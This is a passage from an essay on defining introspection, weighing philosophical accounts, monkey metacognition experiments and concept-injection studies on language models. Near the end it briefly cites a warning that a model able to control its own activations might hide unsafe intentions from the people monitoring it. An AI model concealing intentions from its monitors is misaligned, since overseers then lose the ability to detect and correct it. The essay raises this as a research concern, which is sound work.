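Their results for untrained networks are stronger evidence for this. When OLMo's weights were still random, a classifier could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. In another test, they made stronger alterations to untrained networks and gave them no question to answer. The classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% after a further 256 tokens.

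A network with random weights has no thoughts to represent. The alteration leaves a trace because later activations depend on earlier ones. Training teaches the model to use the trace in its answers, but it could learn to do this without representing the trace as a fact about itself. Rubin and colleagues also warn that their classifier and their model may rely on different features.

### Monkeys that decline hard trials

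Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals since the 1990s. In experiments by J. David Smith and others, monkeys classify images, for example as sparse or dense, and make most of their mistakes near the boundary between categories. The experimenters then add a third response, which skips the trial without a reward or a penalty. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* reports that monkeys can use this response on exactly the trials they are most likely to get wrong.

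Robert Hampton tested memory instead. A monkey saw an image and, after a delay, could either take a test on it or decline the test for a less attractive food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys' memory got worse and they declined more tests as the delay grew longer. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* found that monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, and concluded that they can introspect about how reliable their memories are.

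Carruthers thinks monkeys could do all this without representing their own minds. He points out that beliefs and desires vary in strength. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point to a monkey and the delay after a wrong one is worth −2. If the monkey is 90% confident that an image is dense, answering "dense" is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average. If it is 60% confident, answering is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 points, so it should skip the trial. The monkey has to be uncertain about the image, but doesn't have to represent its uncertainty.

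He explains the memory experiments in a similar way. The monkey can search its memory for what was on the screen. If an image comes to mind, it takes the test, and if nothing does, it chooses the other food. Throughout, it is thinking about the screen, not about its own memory. Smith and colleagues accept that explanations of this general kind work for some of the results, but they think other results require metacognition.

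Crystal and Foote make a distinction similar to the one in Singh and colleagues' threshold example. They define metacognition as involving knowledge of one's own cognitive state, so an animal doesn't show metacognition just by learning to discriminate an internal physiological state. For example, a rat could learn to press a lever when its heart was racing without knowing anything about its mind.

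According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex impairs monkeys' judgments of confidence but not their performance on the task. In one experiment, monkeys used their reaction times as a cue to their accuracy only while researchers were disrupting this area. A monkey's confidence judgments therefore seem to depend partly on something separate from the perception or memory it is judging. Singh and colleagues would like to see this kind of separation in language models. But even in monkeys, the separate process might assess the risk of answering without representing the monkey's state of mind.

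### Feelings that do the work of concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust accepts that these animals may have no concept of mind, but thinks they monitor their own cognition anyway. Proust (2019) describes a long-standing consensus in developmental psychology that people cannot access their mental states until they can represent them *as* mental states, at around age five. Psychologists based this partly on the finding that three-year-olds can't reliably say what they know. She argues in *From comparative studies to interdisciplinary research on metacognition* that research on animals and children is evidence against this consensus. An animal can seek information and monitor how well it is doing without representing its mental states as such. She calls this *procedural* metacognition.

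In her view, the animal relies on feelings. Suppose a woman is trying to remember an actor's name. If she feels that it is about to come to her, she keeps trying, and if she doesn't, she looks it up. This feeling can guide her without her thinking "my memory contains this name". A monkey might have a similar feeling and use it to decide whether to take a test. *How does metacognition work?* (2016) explains why a feeling would suit this job better than a statement about one's mind. Feelings vary in strength and can be pleasant or unpleasant, so they can guide action flexibly.

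Part of the disagreement is about what "meta" means in "metacognition". In an interview with the online magazine 3:AM, Proust distinguishes the classical view, on which metacognition is thinking *about* one's thinking, from a less classical one, on which it only has to control another cognitive process.

Carruthers and Proust both think that monkeys can decline hard trials without metarepresentation. Carruthers thinks the monkey needs only a weak belief about the image and a sense of the risk, while Proust thinks it also has a feeling that depends on how its own perception or memory is working. The difference matters for the broad definition, which requires a system to represent its mental states but not to represent them as mental.

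| Case | Represents a mental state | Represents it as a mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Carruthers's monkey declines because its belief about the image is weak | No | No |
| Proust's monkey declines because of a feeling of uncertainty | Arguably | No |
| A woman declines because she thinks "I'm not sure" | Yes | Yes |
| A woman sees from her reflection that she is angry | Yes | Yes |

### What the requirement gains and loses

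Requiring metarepresentation explains why sentiment analysis isn't introspection, even though sentiment analysis depends on internal states. The requirement also excludes the threshold rule and the model that says "love", without requiring the system to be conscious or to outperform an observer. None of the conditions about causes or access excludes these cases as directly.

Requiring that the state be represented as a state removes the de re clause that made the broad definition broad. People who literally see red when they are angry would no longer count as introspecting unless they understood the colour as a sign of their own anger. Neither would the warehouse robot with the tinted camera image. The robot with a wire that adds "I am afraid" to its beliefs would count, but only if it could use "afraid" to describe a state of itself and did not merely treat the sentence as a signal to hand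 over its parcel.

The requirement could also exclude infants and most animals, depending on what representing a state "as a state" involves. If it involves having a general concept of a mental state, a three-year-old who can't yet say what she knows may be unable to introspect at all, even when she notices that she is sad. A weaker version would require only that she can represent sadness as a condition of hers, and not as something about the room. She might then introspect her sadness before she can introspect her beliefs. Kammerer and Frankish could accept the weaker version more easily, but Proust's monkeys might still fail it, because a feeling of uncertainty could guide them without representing anything as theirs.

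Lindsey's criterion is ambiguous in the same way. His example, "a thought about love", suggests that the model needs a concept of a thought, but his experiments suggest that it may be enough for the model to register that something is unusual.

Whichever version we choose, we can't test it by counting correct reports, because the threshold rule could be right every time. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for other signs. Suppose researchers find a feature in a model that seems to represent "my processing is abnormal". It should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, not just injections. The model should also use it for more than answering questions about injections, for example by becoming more cautious about its other answers. Researchers should also separate the abnormality from whatever normally accompanies it. If the feature responds to large activations, they could create large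 activations without an intervention, and an intervention without large activations.

A feature that passed these tests would be much better evidence than a correct report, though Singh and colleagues say it would not be conclusive. Philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, so they also disagree about what the tests would have to show.

People's own explanations don't settle what guided their choices. In the uncertainty experiments, people who skip a trial often say they did so because they felt unsure whether the image was sparse or dense. They are clearly representing their uncertainty when they say this. But Carruthers points out that they may have chosen the way he thinks the monkeys do, from a weak belief about the image. They may have described the choice in terms of their own minds only when asked.

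## Ways to combine the constraints without losing important cases

Every constraint on introspection seems to exclude an important case along with the one it is meant to exclude. Requiring a distinctive process excludes the woman who sees her anger in a mirror, but on one reading it also excludes the man who works out from his inner speech that he regrets taking the bus. Requiring metarepresentation excludes a rule that merely responds to large activations, but it may also exclude all monkeys. A workable definition has to combine constraints, and there are several ways to do so.

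### Eight cases under five definitions

The table applies five definitions to eight cases. The broad definition is Kammerer and Frankish's, the restricted one is Stoljar's, and the lightweight one is Comșa and Shanahan's. "Better access" is Song and colleagues' definition, under which a system must outperform any outsider who uses no more computation. "Four criteria" is Lindsey's definition, which requires accuracy, grounding, internality and metarepresentation. The last three definitions were written only for AI, so the table uses their closest equivalents for people and animals. It also assumes that the people in these cases say what they have concluded.

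A question mark means that the verdict depends on facts nobody has settled. "Unclear" means that it depends on how we read the definition.

| Case | Broad | Restricted | Lightweight | Better access | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sees in a mirror that she is angry | Yes: she can act on what she learns | No: she could read anyone's face | Yes: her anger caused an accurate report | No: a bystander could see it too | No: the route runs through her face |
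| A scientist infers her own mental state from records or brain scans | Yes as worded, though its authors meant to exclude her | No: the method works on anyone | Yes: the state caused the data and so the report | No: a colleague could read the same data | No: the route runs through her instruments |
| Someone thinks about the weather and answers "I believe it will rain" | Yes: it covers transparency | ? Are beliefs ever conscious? | Yes: the belief leads to the answer | Yes, if others can't predict the answer as well | ? Does the person represent the belief as a belief before answering? |
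| A man infers regret from his inner speech | Yes: it covers self-interpretation | Unclear: only he has the evidence, but the inference is ordinary | Yes, if regret caused the inner speech | Yes, while nobody else can hear it | Unclear: inner speech might count as output |
| A monkey declines a hard trial | ? Does it represent its uncertainty or only the image? | ? Does it represent its uncertainty, and is the uncertainty conscious? | Unclear: declining might not count as a self-report | ? Could an observer predict its errors as well? | No: it puts nothing into words |
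| Gemini infers its temperature from its own sentence | No: a sampling setting isn't a mental state | No: anyone could make the inference | Yes, when it is right | No: another model could read the sentence | No: the route runs through its output |
| A model detects an injected concept | ? Is the pattern enough like a thought, and does the model represent it? | ? Is the state conscious? | Yes: the injection caused an accurate report | ? Could an outside tool do as well with no more computation? | ? Does the model represent the thought as a thought? |
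| A model reports a preference it learned in training | ? Does it represent the preference or merely have it? | ? Is the preference conscious? | ? Did the preference cause the report, or did training produce both? | ? Could an outsider work it out as cheaply? | ? Is the report grounded, and does the model represent the preference as one? |

No case meets all five definitions without qualification. The question marks fall mostly on animals and AI systems, the cases that made a general definition seem useful. Experiments could resolve some of them, for example by comparing a model's reports with those of a simple classifier, but nobody knows how to design an experiment that would settle whether the model's states are conscious.

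The definitions also don't form a single scale from loose to strict. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* contrasts Comșa and Shanahan's "thin" definition with the "thicker" one of Song and colleagues, which is a fair comparison of those two. But Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition admits Gemini's temperature report, which Kammerer and Frankish's broad definition excludes, while the broad definition could admit an animal that never reports anything. Comșa and Shanahan describe their proposal as in line with Kammerer and Frankish's, but the temperature report qualifies only because they replaced "mental states" with "internal states".

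Whether the monkey meets the lightweight definition depends on what counts as a report. Browning and Veit distinguish three kinds of animal self-report. An animal may use a learned symbol for one of its own states, as some apes and parrots seem to do. It may perform a trained action, such as pressing a lever when it feels anxious. Or its choices may reveal its confidence indirectly, as when it declines a trial. If we accept this third kind, the monkey is reporting something, but whether it represents its own uncertainty is still disputed.

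### Requiring every condition

Under the strictest strategy, a process would count as introspection only if it satisfied all five definitions. This would exclude the mirror, the scientist and the temperature report. It would also exclude the monkey, because Lindsey's criteria apply only to what a system puts into words.

Requiring all the constraints at once would leave us unable to say much about models. To decide whether a model introspects an injected concept, we would need to know whether the injected pattern is enough like a thought, whether it is conscious, whether the model represents it as a thought, and whether an outside tool could do as well. If a researcher is 70% confident that each answer favours introspection, and treats the four as independent, she should be only about 24% confident that the model introspects.

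Undisputed cases would also disappear. A woman who notices her anger would not be introspecting if her husband could tell just as reliably and with no more effort. Someone who looks inward and reaches the wrong conclusion would not be introspecting either, since both the lightweight definition and Lindsey's criteria require accuracy. In *Introspection, What?*, Schwitzgebel (2011) describes trying to work out his emotions while writing to a deadline. He has an odd feeling in his cheeks, and if it persists when he stops thinking about the deadline, he may conclude that he is anxious about something else too. If the real cause is sinusitis, he has made an introspective mistake, but a definition that required accuracy would have to classify it as some other kind of mistake.

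Processes that passed every test would probably resemble one another, so requiring all of them might meet Stoljar's demand for a class in which we can learn about some members by studying others. But the class could be nearly empty. Accuracy and grounding are reasonable requirements for an experiment meant to demonstrate introspection, but that doesn't make them part of what introspection is.

### Requiring enough of a cluster

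We could instead require a certain number of conditions without making any single one compulsory. Suppose we count grounding, internality, a distinctive process (in either its evidence or its inference), better access than an observer has, and metarepresentation. The woman at the mirror meets two of these, because her report depends on her anger and she represents it as anger. The scientist and Gemini also meet two each. The man at the bus stop meets at least four if his regret caused his inner speech. The person who answers the question about rain and the model that detects an injection probably each meet at least three.

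Requiring three constraints would therefore exclude the mirror, the scientist and the temperature report, and keep the other three. We would need more evidence to decide whether the monkey and the learned preference qualify.

The conditions overlap, which makes this result less impressive. The woman at the mirror fails three of them for the single reason that everyone can see her face. Requiring three conditions also seems to admit the rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are large enough. The rule's message is grounded and internal, and the rule uses information that the system doesn't normally receive about other systems. We could exclude the rule by requiring metarepresentation, but then we would have to decide how to classify the monkey after all.

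Boyd's clusters support predictions because the properties in each cluster have a common cause. Internality and better access may be connected in this way, since information that stays inside a system is harder for outsiders to get. Metarepresentation doesn't seem to belong with them, because the woman at the mirror has it but lacks both other properties, and the rule may have internality and better access without metarepresentation.

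Browning and Veit recommend several independent tests, involving different senses and background assumptions, that could show whether some of these properties belong together in animals. If animals that passed one test usually passed the rest, a shared capacity would be a better explanation than a separate trick for each. Until we have such evidence, we can sort cases by counting the conditions they meet, but we have little reason to expect discoveries about one case to apply to another.

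### Keeping a broad genus and naming its species

Researchers could use the broad definition of introspection for the general category and name the narrower kinds within it, such as self-interpretation, internal monitoring and metarepresentational monitoring. They could then study the whole category or a single kind without arguing about which is real introspection, much as zoologists study both mammals in general and bats in particular.

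Renero proposes something similar on a smaller scale. She keeps the three conditions that nearly everyone accepts, and treats the causal relation of inner sense theories and the direct relation of acquaintance theories as two compatible modes of access. Singh and colleagues, who note that introspection is "not a univocal notion", also in effect specify which kind of introspection they mean. They limit their criticism to claims about a dedicated capacity, and accept that a model could more easily satisfy an account on which self-knowledge comes from ordinary inference.

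This strategy includes all four human cases. It also includes the mirror and, as the definition is worded, the scientist, but labels them as self-interpretation from public evidence to distinguish them from noticing a feeling. We can include the monkey and the models once we know what they represent. Only the temperature report is excluded, unless we broaden the genus from mental states to internal states, which may also admit a phone that monitors its battery.

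Naming the kind of introspection being tested would also make results easier to interpret. The mixed evidence on privileged access that van Duijn and colleagues describe comes partly from tests of self-prediction and partly from tests of grammar judgments. If these tests measure two different abilities, the results don't conflict and needn't be combined into one verdict on whether models introspect.

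Stoljar could reply that this success comes from studying the species and doesn't show that the genus is scientifically useful. Someone could divide the events that happen on Tuesdays into weddings, landslides and robberies, and study each successfully, but that wouldn't make events that happen on Tuesdays a useful scientific category. Defenders of the genus need some reason to expect findings about one species to help us study another.

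Browning and Veit suggest that systems with similar jobs may arrive at similar solutions. A care robot has to understand the people it looks after, and social problems of this kind did much to shape human minds, so its introspection might come to resemble ours. Kammerer and Frankish describe how AI systems that improve themselves could provide evidence. If these systems repeatedly developed forms of introspection like the human one, that would suggest that few forms work well, whereas if they developed many unrelated forms, that would support Stoljar. The test would need systems that had not learned from human writing, since a language model could resemble us because it had copied us.

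For now, the broad concept of introspection is useful mainly as a name for the topic while experimenters find out which specific kinds, if any, a monkey or an AI model has.

### Defining introspection for a purpose

Song and colleagues chose their definition to pick out self-reports that could replace outside evaluation. Li, a language model researcher at MIT, has a related aim in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), which is to let ordinary users ask a model why it did something without specialist tools. On Li's definition, a model introspects if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its behaviour or internal mechanisms.

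Suppose a model tells a doctor that a patient has acid reflux, but only because the doctor had suggested it. Li's definition requires three things:

- *Self-consistency*: the model describes itself accurately. Here, it should admit that the doctor's suggestion influenced the diagnosis.
- *Causality*: the model's behaviour and its description change together. If developers train it to ignore such suggestions, it should start saying so. If they train it only to say that it ignores them, it should start ignoring them.
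- *Privileged access*: the model explains itself better than another model could, given the same resources for training and answering and access to everything the first model reads and writes.

Li matches self-consistency to Lindsey's accuracy criterion and causality to grounding. Privileged access corresponds to internality and provides a measurable test of it. This test is more permissive than Lindsey's rule because it lets the model write some reasoning before it answers, as long as another model couldn't reconstruct the explanation from that reasoning alone. Li leaves out metarepresentation because it has no obvious practical benefit for explaining models.

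This definition would exclude the temperature report and could include the learned preference without anyone deciding whether the model is conscious. But the second half of the causal requirement is an odd condition on introspection. If a woman became angry whenever she said she was angry, her statements would be true more often, but she would be discovering less about herself. Her case is closer to that of McGeer's vegetarian, who makes her description of herself true by living up to it. Making a description true this way would be a fault when the description is of a passing state. For example, training a model to claim that it detects an injected thought shouldn't create the thought.

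Li wants the requirement for practical reasons. Developers could control a model by changing how it describes itself, and a model that had to match its own explanations might rely more on mechanisms that people can describe. Li concedes that developers may be unable to enforce the requirement across every kind of training.

Other purposes call for other conditions. Someone looking for evidence of consciousness may care a great deal about metarepresentation, which higher-order theories connect with consciousness, and not at all about whether a classifier could have produced the same report with less computation. The report may not matter to someone worried about concealment. *In-Context Neurofeedback* warns that a model able to control its own activations might hide unsafe intentions from the people monitoring it. Such a model would need information its monitors lacked, but would have no reason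 to report it.

Categories defined by a purpose can support some generalisations. Gardeners call a plant a weed because they don't want it, and they know a lot about clearing weeds, even though dandelions and bindweed are only distantly related. Similarly, engineers could learn which kinds of training make self-reports trustworthy while knowing little about how a given model produces them.

Li expects privileged access to extend to many kinds of explanation, because a model can explain itself using mechanisms it already has, while an outside model must learn to approximate them. But Li suspects that some kinds, such as identifying the circuit responsible for an answer, won't emerge from ordinary training. If so, a model's success at describing its preferences would be little evidence that it could describe its circuits.

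### Treating introspection as many processes

Schwitzgebel argues that most introspective judgments come from several processes at once, and that the mixture differs from one judgment to the next. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for the one process that is introspection. He compares this to taking in a poster at a psychology conference, which people do without a special faculty for it. They look at the poster, listen to the presenter, ask questions and reject interpretations that seem too silly.

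His attempt to work out his emotions is an example. He noticed his pursed lips and a tightness in his chest, pictured a blank screen, thought about how little time he had left, and decided that he was tense about the deadline. He was partly perceiving his body and partly drawing inferences from his situation. The emotion may also have influenced the judgment more directly, and the judgment may have influenced the emotion, turning a vague unease, partly due to too much coffee, into anxiety about the deadline.

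He says that to introspect, a person must devote attention to reaching a judgment about their present or very recent conscious experience. They must also use, or try to use, some abilities that work only on their own mind, and they must aim for the judgment to be sensitive, in a fairly direct way, to the state it is about.

This last condition concerns an aim, so a person can meet it and still be wrong, as Schwitzgebel would be if sinusitis had misled him. The sentence about the haecceities of applesauce doesn't meet it, and so isn't introspective, because the speaker creates the state he describes and isn't trying to track anything. A scientist who relies only on brain images isn't introspecting either, because she isn't using an ability special to her own case.

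The woman at the mirror fails for the same reason if she relies only on her reflection. But if her reflection makes her wonder whether she is angry, and she then attends to how she feels, what she saw can be part of her introspection, as Schwitzgebel's pursed lips were part of his. The definitions in the table have no obvious way to handle this mixture, because each is a test of whether a single route to the judgment is of the right kind.

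The person who answers the question about rain introspects their belief only if they consciously experience it, and the same is true of the man at the bus stop and his regret. Otherwise, Schwitzgebel thinks, people learn about such attitudes in roughly the way they learn about other people's attitudes, with some extra help from experiences such as inner speech.

The aim condition seems to exclude the woman on the phone, who wasn't trying to find out how she felt when she noticed her anger. Schwitzgebel says that judgments that "pop to mind unbidden" aren't introspective unless we are liberal about what counts as an aim. He is willing to consider this but prefers to leave the boundary vague. It is also hard to say whether a monkey or a language model has the right aim. A model that answers a question about itself may have no aim at all, or may aim only to give a plausible answer.

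Trying to introspect does not guarantee success, either. Someone might sincerely try to describe their visual experience and merely repeat what they expected it to be like. By Schwitzgebel's condition, this person was attempting to introspect, but we would still need evidence of grounding to show that they had learned anything from the attempt.

Schwitzgebel accepts that introspective processes have "no common cognitive core", so his account doesn't give Stoljar a class unified by a mechanism. But he says much the same about memory and vision, which scientists study successfully. They have made progress partly by finding patients who lost one ability and kept another, and so learning which processes can be impaired separately. In 2011, Schwitzgebel knew of no clear pattern of this kind for introspection.

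In experiments on language models, Macar and colleagues' changes to Gemma's gate features mainly affected whether it detected an injection, while Lederman and Mahowald's supplying of the injected word mainly affected whether other models named the concept. Detecting a disturbance and identifying a thought may therefore be separate abilities, and findings about one may not hold for the other, even in the same model.
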